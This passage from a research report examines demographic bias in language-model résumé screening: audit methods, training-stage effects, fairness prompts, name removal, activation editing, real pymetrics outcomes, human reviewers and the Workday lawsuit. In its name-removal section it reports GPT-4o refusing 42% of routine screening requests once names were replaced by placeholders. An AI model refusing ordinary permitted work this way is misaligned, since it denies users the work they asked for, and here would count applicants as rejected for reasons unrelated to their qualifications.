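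Chat models have a similar weakness. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) created 102 fictional candidates for 17 occupations and presented each candidate's record in five forms: the original, a wordier version, one in paragraphs, one with AI-polished prose, and one with the kind of errors that occur when software extracts text from a document. An automatic check rejected versions that lost or added qualifications. Six small open models scored each résumé separately, and the researchers compared the scores of two candidates for the same job.

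Changing the form of both résumés changed the result in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons, depending on the model. These figures include changes to or from a tie, so complete reversals were less common. The best model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave the stronger candidate a higher score 78% of the time, but its results changed in 30% of comparisons. The study did not include larger commercial models, which may be steadier.

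Random instability should favour each group about equally often, so it should mostly cancel out in a large test. It could easily produce a gap in a test with a few dozen résumés, but it is a poor explanation for a gap that keeps its direction over tens of thousands of pairs. The prompt's effect does not cancel out this way, because every pair in a test may share the same prompt. Gao and colleagues used a single prompt throughout, so their 24,024 pairs give a precise estimate for that prompt and no information about others.

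Studies can also appear to conflict because they use different baselines. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with names to the same résumés without names. One Gemini model scored a weak candidate lower when the résumé had a Black, Hispanic or white name than when it had no name, while a Claude model scored two stronger candidates higher with a name from any of these groups. A study that compared only Black names with no name would have reported a penalty for the Gemini model and an advantage for the Claude model, even though white names moved each model's scores in the same direction as Black names.

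### Separating qualifications from proxies

Tests that change only the name hold qualifications constant. Real groups of applicants differ in education and experience, so a system's results for a real pool can be quite different. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) tried to measure both kinds of disparity at once. They used American population statistics to generate about 61,000 résumés for five occupations, with education, experience, names and home states varying by gender, race and age roughly as they do in the population.

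Models scored each résumé from 0 to 100, and Yu and colleagues divided the average difference between two groups into three parts:

total = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

Qualifications here are education and years of experience. Proxies are the name and the state, which can reveal a person's group but should not affect the score. The method estimates what the average score would be if some characteristics of one group took the values they have in the other. A hypothetical model shows the calculation:

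| Applicants | Average score |
|---|---|
| Women, as they are | 70.0 |
| Men, with women's qualifications, names and states | 68.5 |
| Men, with their own qualifications but women's names and states | 70.5 |
| Men, as they are | 70.0 |

The first step gives a direct effect of −1.5 for men. Restoring men's qualifications adds 2.0, and restoring their names and states subtracts 0.5, for a total of zero. The effect of qualifications may depend on the names that accompany them, so Yu and colleagues also make the last two changes in reverse order and average the results.

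An audit that compared this model's average scores for men and women would correctly find no gender gap. An audit that compared its scores for identical résumés under men's and women's names would find a preference for women, and would also be correct. An employer might defend score differences due to experience as relevant to the job, but could not defend differences due to a name that way.

Yu and colleagues examined 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and either race or gender. In six, the direct and indirect effects cancelled out, leaving no clear total gap. In 53, both qualifications and proxies had a clear effect. Adding a photograph to the résumé strengthened the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

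The direct effect is the hardest part to interpret. It appeared in 49 of the 80 combinations without photographs, although those résumés never stated race or gender. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that models infer a person's group from the rest of the résumé and act on it. Some of the effect may instead come from names, because the analysis sorts characteristics with many possible values into broader categories, which could lose information. Deciding which characteristics are qualifications and which are proxies is also a judgement. The study treats years of experience as a qualification, but someone could object that a job doesn't need as many years as the model rewards. The researchers have not yet tested whether their method can recover a bias of known size, and they leave that for future work.

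### What a convincing audit needs

Researchers first need to know how much a model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same. Keita and colleagues found that the top five jobs GPT-4o-mini suggested for male and female versions of a résumé often differed. But in a small check with eight résumés, the lists differed about as much when the prompt did not change. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the overlap was 0.527 between answers for men and women and 0.517 between two answers to the same prompt. Without the repeated runs, this ordinary variation would have looked like an effect of gender. Setting a model to give its most likely answer reduces the variation but does not guarantee identical answers.

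If a model sees two candidates together, the test must also swap their order, because many models favour whichever candidate comes first, as Rozado's hiring study found. Averaging the results for both orders cancels this order effect, but it can also hide other preferences. A model that always picked the first candidate would choose each gender 50% of the time, even if it would favour men without the order effect. An audit should therefore report how often the same candidate wins in both positions. Scoring candidates separately avoids the order effect, but it can't replace a side-by-side test if the employer's system compares candidates that way.

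A test for hiring bias should use several prompt wordings, as should surveys of models' values. At least one wording should match the employer's actual prompt. Keita and colleagues found that telling models to judge by the name alone increased the pay gap in eight of ten cases, even though the models still received the full résumé. Telling them to act as a fairness-trained expert narrowed the gap in some cases and widened it in others. Gaebler and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5 are more persuasive than most because the gaps stayed in the same direction when the prompt changed.

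A finding of no bias also needs enough data behind it. For a test with matched pairs, the approximate number required is:

pairs needed = 7.84 × *d* / *g*²

Here *d* is the share of pairs in which the two candidates get different decisions, and *g* is the gap the test should detect, both as fractions. The constant gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual significance level. With *d* at 5.8%, the figure for GPT-3.5 in the race test, detecting a 2-point gap takes about 1,140 pairs, and a half-point gap takes about 18,200. A study with 1,000 pairs could easily miss a gap that Gao and colleagues would find.

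Finally, researchers should show that their test can detect an effect when there is one. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of three current models, points out that studies rarely do this. It first confirmed that the models responded to real differences in candidates' quality. It then tried to provoke bias with weaker candidates, looser prompts and language about "culture fit", but the effects of race and gender remained very small. This is better evidence of fairness than a single test that finds no bias, though a model that responds to a better degree may still not detect the name meant to signal race.

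Researchers could check an audit more strictly by training a copy of the model to mark down applicants with Black names by a known amount, then having colleagues who don't know the amount run the full audit on it. Repeating this with smaller amounts would show the smallest bias the audit can detect. If the audit found a planted gap of 2 points but missed one of half a point, a finding of "no bias" in the original model would rule out only the larger gap.

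## Where hiring bias enters in training and how well it can be removed

In the most direct comparison of training stages so far, post-training made ten open models better at judging qualifications but harder on older applicants. On average, it had smaller effects on how the models treated applicants by race and gender, and these came largely from a few models. Telling a model to be fair does not reliably remove bias. Removing names helps when nothing else on the résumé reveals the applicant's group. Editing a model's internal activity has worked best in tests, but employers cannot do this with the leading commercial models.

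### Comparing models before and after post-training

A hiring bias could come from the text used in pretraining, or from the example answers and ratings used in post-training. Tests on finished models cannot show which. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), for instance, tested six models on three tasks and detected 22 gender biases, all favouring women, and 21 racial or ethnic biases, all favouring minorities. Overcorrection in post-training would explain this pattern, but the paper offers it only as a hypothesis, because testing it properly requires comparing a base model with the assistant built from it. If both show the same gap, it probably comes from pretraining. If only the assistant shows it, post-training either created the gap or brought out a bias already latent in the base model.

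Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, made this comparison for ten open models, including Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and IBM's Granite 4. They used data from job advertisements and online career profiles to create ten hiring decisions for each of 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree. In each decision, the model had to choose which of two applicants with different job titles, degrees and skills to interview for a vacancy. The researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation year to create all eight combinations of Black or white, male or female, and older (45 to 58) or younger (22 to 35). They ran each version 20 times, listing that applicant first in half of the runs, so each base model and each finished model made 121,600 decisions.

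The table shows how much each characteristic changed an applicant's chance of selection across the ten models, in percentage points.

| Characteristic | Base models | Finished models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black name instead of white | −0.3 | +1.2 | +1.5 |
| Woman's name instead of man's | +2.0 | +3.1 | +1.1 |
| Older instead of younger | −2.1 | −5.7 | −3.6 |

Post-training changed the treatment of age most consistently. Eight of the ten models became less likely to choose older applicants. Granite 4 went from no age gap to a penalty of 10 points, while Falcon H1 and Qwen 3.5 improved slightly. Post-training also made qualifications matter more. How well applicants' titles, degrees and skills matched the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5% after post-training. Race, gender and age together explained about 1.5% both before and after.

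The results on race and gender give only limited support to the idea favoured by Gao and colleagues that post-training reversed an older bias. Gemma 3 and Granite 4 fit it well, since their base versions penalised Black names by about 7 points and the names had almost no effect on their finished versions. Across the other models, the average change on race was close to zero. Seven of the ten base models already favoured women, so post-training cannot be the only source of that preference. It may come partly from media and university text, or from text that older assistants wrote, as Rozado suggested. The finished models also lacked the penalty on Black men that earlier researchers found in several chat models. None was less likely to choose younger Black men than younger white men, and six were more likely to.

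The age result is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, some base models could barely do the task. Matching skills had no clear effect on the base version of Granite 4, so it may show no age gap because it can't judge applicants, rather than because it is fair. Second, the profiles gave older and younger applicants the same job title and skills. A model might therefore treat a 55-year-old as someone who took decades longer to reach the same position, and a model that pays more attention to careers might do this more. Older applicants would still lose out, but because their careers seemed slow rather than because of a general stereotype about age.

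Asking models for their opinions would not have revealed the problem. When *BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models to respond to claims that organisations benefit more from hiring younger or older workers, nine leaned toward older workers. The two papers tested different models, so the comparison is loose, but the mismatch resembles the pattern for dialect, where models give favourable answers about a group but rate its members lower.

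### How much post-training matters

Other comparisons differ on the size of the effect. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026), models chose among invented candidates whose profiles openly stated these characteristics. Identity had small effects in base models and much larger effects in post-trained versions of the same models. Post-training lowered the chances of disabled candidates and moved the effects of race and gender in the opposite direction. The effects were larger than those Bone and colleagues found, possibly because an openly stated identity is closer to the cases post-training covers than a name or graduation year is. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), which scored the expertise in models' answers instead of hiring decisions, found that post-training generally raised the scores but left the order of demographic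 groups much the same.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) used a stronger method, training two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own set of example answers and on the other's. Models trained on the same examples should behave alike if the examples caused a bias, while models built from the same base should behave alike if pretraining caused it. Across 32 biases, the base model mattered more than the examples. Most of these biases were errors of reasoning, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate, so the result may not apply to hiring. Researchers could use the same swap to study age bias, by taking a model that penalises older applicants and training its base model on the examples used for a model that doesn't.

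Bone and colleagues looked for the training stage responsible for the bias, using the intermediate versions that the Olmo project publishes. The table lists the stages in order, ending with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The first three columns of figures show gaps in percentage points, with parentheses around those that could be due to chance. The last column shows how strongly matching skills affected the choice.

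| Stage completed | Older applicants | Black names | Women's names | Effect of matching skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | −5.1 | +2.0 | +2.6 | 1.30 |
| Example answers | −10.1 | (−0.4) | +2.6 | 1.94 |
| Better and worse answers | −9.4 | (−0.2) | +2.3 | 2.27 |
| Reinforcement learning | −9.3 | (−0.1) | +2.4 | 2.38 |

Training on example answers doubled the age penalty, removed a slight preference for Black names and left the preference for women unchanged. It also produced the largest improvement in matching skills. The later stages barely changed any of the three gaps. For Olmo, the problem seems to come from the examples rather than from ratings or rewards. But this is one model, and Bone and colleagues did not identify which examples were responsible.

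Ratings can still introduce biases in other models, and not always in the direction expected from the overcorrection argument. Many developers use a reward model, a separate model that scores answers during post-training. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) compared reward models' scores for stereotyped sentences with their scores for sentences that contradicted the stereotype. Every reward model tested favored the stereotyped version on gender and the contradicting version on religion.

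### Why agreement between models shuts people out

Applicants usually apply to several employers, so the harm from a bias depends partly on whether different employers' models share it. Systemic exclusion, in which every employer or system rejects the same applicant, can increase even if no model has demographic bias.

Suppose four employers each interview 25 of the same 100 applicants, and none of them considers race, gender or age. If their choices are unrelated, each applicant has about a 32% chance (0.75⁴) of getting no interviews. If all four use the same model with the same job description, the same 25 people get all 100 interviews and the other 75 get none.

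Using different models does less than expected to keep the same applicants from being rejected everywhere. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated employers who each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the employers' choices were unrelated. Some of those applicants may have been poorly suited to the job, but the models' deviations from human ratings of the same résumés were also correlated, more strongly among the more accurate models.

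Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. If each model rejected half of the applicants independently, this would happen to about 1% of them. The actual rate was 5.6% for the base models and 17.3% for the finished ones. Most of the increase came from the models agreeing more about qualifications. The average correlation between two models' choices, leaving aside race, gender and age, rose by 0.38, while the correlation between their demographic biases rose by 0.09.

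Bias affected who was excluded. In base models, the exclusion rate ranged from 2.9% for the least excluded of the eight groups to 8.3% for the most excluded. In finished models, it ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%, and averaged 14.5% for younger applicants and 20.1% for older ones. Post-training therefore widened the gap between the least and most excluded groups from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points. The relative gap shrank, with the most excluded group going from almost three times as likely to be excluded as the least excluded group to less than twice as likely.

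The exclusion rates depend heavily on the task. When models rated applicants one at a time from 1 to 10, the age penalty appeared again, but exclusion ranged from 47% to 55% across groups for the finished models and stayed below 1% for the base models. The 17.3% figure is therefore not a forecast for the labour market. The profiles were also short lists of facts instead of full résumés, and the simulation had no employers competing for the same people. Repeated rejection by a real vendor's software would be more direct evidence.

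Competition between employers could offset some of the harm. In the example with four employers, the 25 favoured applicants can take only one job each, so employers with unfilled jobs would have to look further down their lists. Kim and colleagues simulated such a market, with 60 applicants and 30 employers hiring one person each. People who got jobs were more likely to get one they preferred if every employer used the same model. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. When employers chose at random, someone who applied to all 30 was about seven times as likely to find work as someone who applied to one, but only about twice as likely when employers shared a model. However, an applicant at the bottom of a shared ranking still has little chance anywhere, and employers sharing a model were less likely to hire the best applicants than employers using several recent models.

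### Telling the model to be fair

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Earlier researchers had found that this worked, and Karvonen and Marks (2025) confirmed it under similar conditions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They tested four instructions, ranging from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement about equal opportunity. Two of the four warned against favouring disadvantaged groups. With these instructions, gaps by race and gender were close to zero in a simple test where a model read a résumé and decided whether to interview the applicant.

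The researchers then made the prompt more like a real employer's by adding the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from the careers page of Meta or General Motors. Some versions also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Even with the same fairness instructions, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female applicants. The racial gap for Mistral Small 24B, for example, rose from 2 to 11 points. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Removing every phrase about diversity from that description made little difference.

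This may be partly because the models were more selective in the realistic test. In the simple test, the four open models accepted 86% to 95% of applicants, which left little room for a gap. In the realistic one, they accepted 40% to 83%, so many more decisions were close. Employers who test a fairness instruction on a model that accepts almost everyone could therefore overestimate how well the instruction works.

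The gap disappeared for the three commercial models when the prompt asked for a brief explanation before the decision, but it returned when the prompt also required a top candidate. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's identity, and none of the model's explanations mentioned race or gender. It accepted one résumé under the name Tamika Williams, citing an engineering degree and leadership experience, but rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, partly on the grounds that most of the experience was in government and the military.

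The Japanese experiment in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* converted 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format and had five models score each one under 12 men's and 12 women's names. Résumés with women's names scored 0.162 points higher on a ten-point scale. The experiment also tested an instruction, in Japanese, to completely disregard the applicant's name and gender. The gap was then 0.137 points, a reduction that could be due to chance. The women's advantage shrank for GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek but grew for Llama. The experiment tested only one wording, and another might work better, though the fairness-trained role that Keita and colleagues tried was no more reliable.

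### Removing the name

The same experiment used an OpenAI program that finds personal details and replaces them with a placeholder. It replaced every name, and women's advantage nearly disappeared, falling by 0.135 points. Removing the names did not noticeably change scores overall.

This result was nearly guaranteed, because the male and female versions of each résumé differed only in the name. Removing the name made them identical, so any remaining difference was noise. Identical résumés got different scores about 17% of the time, even though the researchers had set the models to give their most likely answer. The experiment confirms that the name caused the gap, but it doesn't show that removing names would make decisions fair on real résumés, where hobbies, languages and other proxies remain.

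Karvonen and Marks tested one such proxy by adding membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. They used two historically Black institutions, Howard and Morehouse, and two mostly white ones, Georgetown and Emory. The models favoured applicants with links to the Black colleges. Age would be at least as hard to hide. The graduation year was the only sign of age in the test by Bone and colleagues, but a real résumé also has dates for every job.

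Removing names can also cause practical problems. In the Japanese experiment, GPT-4o refused 42% of requests when a placeholder replaced the name, so the results for name removal cover only the other four models. An employer whose system treated a refusal as a rejection would reject applicants for reasons unrelated to their qualifications.

### Editing the model's internal activity

Karvonen and Marks tried to stop models from using race and gender even when the prompt reveals them. As a model reads, each layer represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers. Characteristics such as gender often correspond to a direction in the space these numbers define, so a model's activity lies further one way for men and further the other way for women. The method has four steps:

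1. Run the model on invented decision scenarios that differ in race or gender, and average its activity for each group at every layer.
2. Subtract one group's average from the other's to find the direction that separates them. The researchers also divided each number by its usual variation, so that a few very large numbers would not dominate, and scaled the result to a length of 1.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
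4. When the model reads a real résumé, move its activity to that midpoint and leave everything else unchanged.

For activity *v*, direction *u* and midpoint *b*, the edit is:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

Here *v*·*u* is the position of the activity along the direction. Suppose a layer used only two numbers, with *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and *b* = 3. One résumé produces (4, 2) with a white name and (2.8, 0.4) with a Black name, which are at positions 4 and 2. The edit moves the first down by 1 and the second up by 1 along *u*. Both become (3.4, 1.2), so the later layers receive the same input for either name. In a real model the match is only approximate, because a name can also affect activity in other directions.

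When the researchers applied the edit to four open models in the realistic tests, gaps usually fell below 1 point and always stayed below 2.5 points. The edit also reduced the gap when college membership indicated race, although the invented scenarios had not used colleges this way. This suggests that the edit affected something more general than the response to names. Earlier work by other researchers, on two smaller models, removed only about half of the bias and carried over poorly to new prompts.

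To check for side effects, they gave each model MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and recorded how many applicants it accepted.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before, realistic test | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
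| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Two models lost almost no general ability, and the loss was clearest in Gemma 3 12B. Deleting the direction, instead of moving activity to the midpoint, had left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

The acceptance rates are more worrying, because the edit may have made Gemma 3 12B more lenient in general. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in the realistic test mainly to the correction of bias, but this model's rate rose by 13.5 points, which is probably too much for that explanation. Even with gaps of 12 points on both race and gender, treating everyone like the most favoured group would raise the overall rate by only about 12 points. A knowledge test also does not measure whether an edited model still picks the better-qualified applicant. Researchers could check this by repeating Bone and colleagues' measurements of qualifications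 before and after the edit.

An employer can use this method only if the model is open or the developer applies it. The experiments covered résumés for technology jobs, two racial groups and two genders, but not age. The same steps might work with graduation years, but removing the age penalty would do little to reduce overall exclusion, since younger applicants also faced an exclusion rate of 14.5%. Bone and colleagues suggest that companies develop their own post-training data instead of relying on the same public collections, and that regulators measure how similar different employers' biases are. More varied training could reduce exclusion by making models' decisions differ more often, but if some decisions differed because the models judged qualifications less well, employers would make worse hires.

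## Hiring systems in use: outcomes, human reviewers and the law

None of the experiments described so far followed real applicants through an employer's hiring process, where a recruiter may read the application after the software does. Most of the race and gender gaps in those experiments were too small to breach the four-fifths threshold. Claude 3 Haiku was an exception in the test by Gao and colleagues, where it advanced about 79% as many men as women.

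The best evidence about real applicants comes from an older kind of software. It shows that a vendor's overall figures can look acceptable even when some of the jobs it screens for have large racial gaps.

### Four million real applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines recommendations that the vendor pymetrics made between December 2018 and December 2022. The data cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The vendor supplied the data but had no power to edit or block the research.

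The pymetrics system scored applicants on how they played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. It was not a language model and did not read résumés. For each client, pymetrics trained a program to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The program then gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a recommendation. On average, 41.8% of applications were not recommended. Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections because each position drew about 2,400 applications, too many for people to read. They could not see what employers did next.

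Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of the lowest rate to the highest is 0.90, above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, and the vendor's own researchers had reported a similar result. But American guidelines apply the rule to each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues did this, counting a position as having adverse impact if its ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance after correcting for the number of positions tested.

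| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Members of the group who applied to at least one of them | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to them | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most favoured one | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Adverse impact on Black applicants appeared in 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions, compared with 3.1% of sales positions.

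*AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (Stanford HAI, 2026), the researchers' own summary, gives 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but in the paper they are shares of applications. The summary also says such tools "increase racial bias", which the study can't establish because it has no record of whom the same employers would have chosen without the software.

The cause of the gaps is unclear, because the scores did not use names or résumés and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. The gaps may come from using current employees as examples of good workers. If most of those employees belonged to one group, and that group tended to play the games differently from others, the program would favour applicants who played like them.

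About 60% of applicants did not report their race, and the researchers could not test positions where fewer than 30 people did. They expect the true number of affected applications to be higher. They also had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so the gaps do not show how many qualified people pymetrics turned away.

### How an overall average hides gaps

To illustrate the problem, Stanford HAI describes a hypothetical vendor that screens 100 Black and 100 white applicants for a warehouse job and the same numbers for a finance job.

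| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.17 |
| Finance | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both together | 110 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 0.92 |

The combined ratio of 0.92 raises no concern, although the finance job is far below the threshold. To check whether chance could explain the gap in finance, Bommasani and colleagues' method uses this statistic:

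*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two groups' recommendation rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the rate for both groups together. For the finance job, the value is (0.6 − 0.4) / √(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02), or about 2.8. A value of at least 1.96 counts as significant, so this job shows adverse impact on Black applicants.

Even if no job favours Black applicants, an average across jobs can also hide a gap when the two groups tend to apply for different jobs. Suppose the vendor recommends 80% of all applicants for a warehouse job, but 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants for a finance job. If 300 Black applicants apply for the warehouse job and 100 for the finance job, while 100 white applicants apply for the warehouse job and 300 for the finance job, the vendor recommends 275 of 400 Black applicants (69%)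 and 230 of 400 white applicants (58%). The vendor appears to favour Black applicants overall, but in finance it recommends them at only 0.7 times the white rate.

When hundreds of jobs are tested separately for adverse impact, some will fail by chance. The share of pymetrics positions with adverse impact on Black applicants is 10.6% with a correction for multiple tests and 17.6% without it.

Gao and colleagues report one race gap for each language model, averaged over thousands of advertisements. This average could hide gaps that run in opposite directions for different jobs in the same way.

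### Rejection from every position

Simulations with language models suggest that employers who use similar software may all reject the same people. A similar pattern appears among real applicants in the pymetrics data. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If the decisions had been unrelated and each had rejected 41.8% of people, about 3% (0.418⁴) would have got none. Of those who applied to ten, 4% got none, compared with almost nobody if the decisions had been unrelated. These comparisons are rough because rejection rates varied from job to job, but Bommasani and colleagues used the actual rates and still found that more people were rejected for every position they applied to than chance would produce.

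Some of this follows from how the system worked. An applicant's game results stayed on file for 330 days, so one poor session could affect every application in that period. Also, 42 of the models scored applicants for more than one employer, and an applicant scored twice by the same model would get the same score.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed a field experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent fictitious applications to 108 companies. Applicants in that experiment were rejected everywhere they applied about as often as would be expected if the companies' decisions were unrelated. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess of total rejections in their own data may therefore be a distinctive effect of relying on one vendor. But Kline and colleagues designed their applicants to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and several employers would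 probably reject a weak applicant even if they shared no software. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the excess came from the shared vendor.

The researchers also had pymetrics score 939 past applicants with 495 of its models. Even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 models. However, people do not apply for every kind of job. When the researchers limited the simulation to positions linked to people's real applications by shared applicants, people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection from every position below 0.1%. They would have needed 10 if decisions had been unrelated. Most people in the data had applied to only one pymetrics position.

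### The missing data on language models

Researchers have no comparable public record of what happens to applicants when employers use language models. Eightfold, which sells hiring software, has published a comparison based on real applicants, but it has a commercial interest in the result. Gaebler and colleagues used real applications to a Texas school district, but they ran the models themselves and the scores did not affect anyone's chances. Bommasani and colleagues depended on a vendor's voluntary cooperation and worry that their findings will make other vendors less willing to share data. They recommend that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the European Union already does for large online platforms.

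The pymetrics study confirms that software can produce large gaps in real use, but it does not show that name-swapping tests would predict them. A name-swapping test would have found no gap at pymetrics, because the scores did not depend on names. To check whether these tests predict real gaps for language models, researchers could run one on a screener that an employer already uses, separately for each job, and see whether the jobs with the largest gaps in the test were also those where real applicants from the same groups did worst.

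### Whether human reviewers correct the bias

Many employers leave the final decision to a person, who could in principle overrule a biased recommendation. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 figure that only 21% of companies reject applicants without human review. The paper's experiment, the University of Washington study mentioned earlier, tested whether 528 people in the United States would correct biased recommendations.

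In each round, participants read a short job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three candidates for an interview. Two of the candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and these four had similar qualifications. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him. All the candidates were men, and their names and memberships of student or heritage associations indicated their race. Eight of the 16 jobs were well paid, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager, and eight were low paid, such as housekeeper and usher.

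Participants believed that an AI had made the recommendations, but the researchers had set them in advance. The first round had no recommendations, and later rounds had balanced, moderately biased or extremely biased ones in random order. The moderate bias either matched or reversed the preferences of embedding models like those in Wilson and Caliskan's résumé study. Because participants had to choose three people, they always chose more from one group than the other. The table compares how often the recommendations favoured white candidates with how often participants did.

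| Recommendations | Well-paid jobs: AI | Well-paid jobs: participants | Low-paid jobs: AI | Low-paid jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Balanced | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Always favour white candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
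| Always favour the other group | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

When the bias was moderate, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the recommendations. They resisted extreme bias slightly, but still followed it about 85% to 91% of the time. The direction of the bias made little difference, so human review would be a poor safeguard whether a model favours Black or white applicants.

Some participants took an Implicit Association Test about race and status, which employees sometimes take in training on unconscious bias, before they chose candidates. Their choices were less stereotypical, by up to 13 percentage points. The evidence for this is weak, because the overall pattern was statistically significant but none of the individual comparisons was. Participants' test scores, hiring experience and familiarity with AI in recruitment did not predict their choices.

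Participants who considered the recommendations unimportant were still influenced by some of them. Their choices shifted by only 4 points on average when extreme recommendations followed the stereotype, favouring white candidates for well-paid jobs and others for low-paid ones, but by 49 points when the recommendations reversed it. They may have recognised the familiar bias but missed the reverse. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias.

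The experiment probably overstates how readily a recruiter would accept bad advice. The four main candidates were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the recommendation. Most were not experienced recruiters, and they would never have to work with the person they chose. The experiment shows that a recommendation can determine which of several similar candidates people choose, but not that it would lead them to pass over a much better one.

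Recruiters sometimes overrule software. Bommasani and colleagues cite research on jobs with fewer applications, where 18% to 31% of candidates ranked in the bottom half could still reach the shortlist. With thousands of applications, a reviewer may see only the people the software recommends and have no chance to reconsider those it rejected. An employer could have reviewers judge a random sample of applications, including rejected ones, before they see the software's scores. Participants in the experiment chose evenly when they had no recommendations, so their unaided choices would have been a useful check.

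### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability. This is the best-known American lawsuit over AI hiring tools, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. Workday sells personnel software, including tools that help employers sort applications, and says more than 11,500 organisations use it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) sets out the claims, including Mobley's that employers using Workday's platform rejected all of the more than 100 applications he had made since 2017. Four other people over 40 describe hundreds of applications with almost no interviews.

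Workday can face a claim even though it did not employ these applicants or offer the jobs, because federal discrimination law covers employers' agents as well as employers. The court reasoned in 2024 that an employer should not be able to escape liability by handing its hiring to someone else (Duane Morris, *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*). The plaintiffs alleged that Workday's software recommends some candidates and rejects others, which the court considered participation in the hiring decision. A vendor whose software only applied an employer's rule, such as requiring a driving licence, would probably have a stronger defence.

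The case rests mainly on disparate impact, the legal term for a claim based on adverse impact. The plaintiffs must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and prove that it caused the disparity. So far, the court has mostly decided which claims can go forward. In May 2025 it let applicants aged 40 or over join a collective age discrimination claim. At that stage, the plaintiffs needed little more than plausible allegations that the same system had affected all of these applicants.

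In March 2026, Judge Rita Lin rejected Workday's argument that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. She also dismissed a disability claim by a plaintiff with cancer and asthma because the complaint did not allege that the software could detect either condition.

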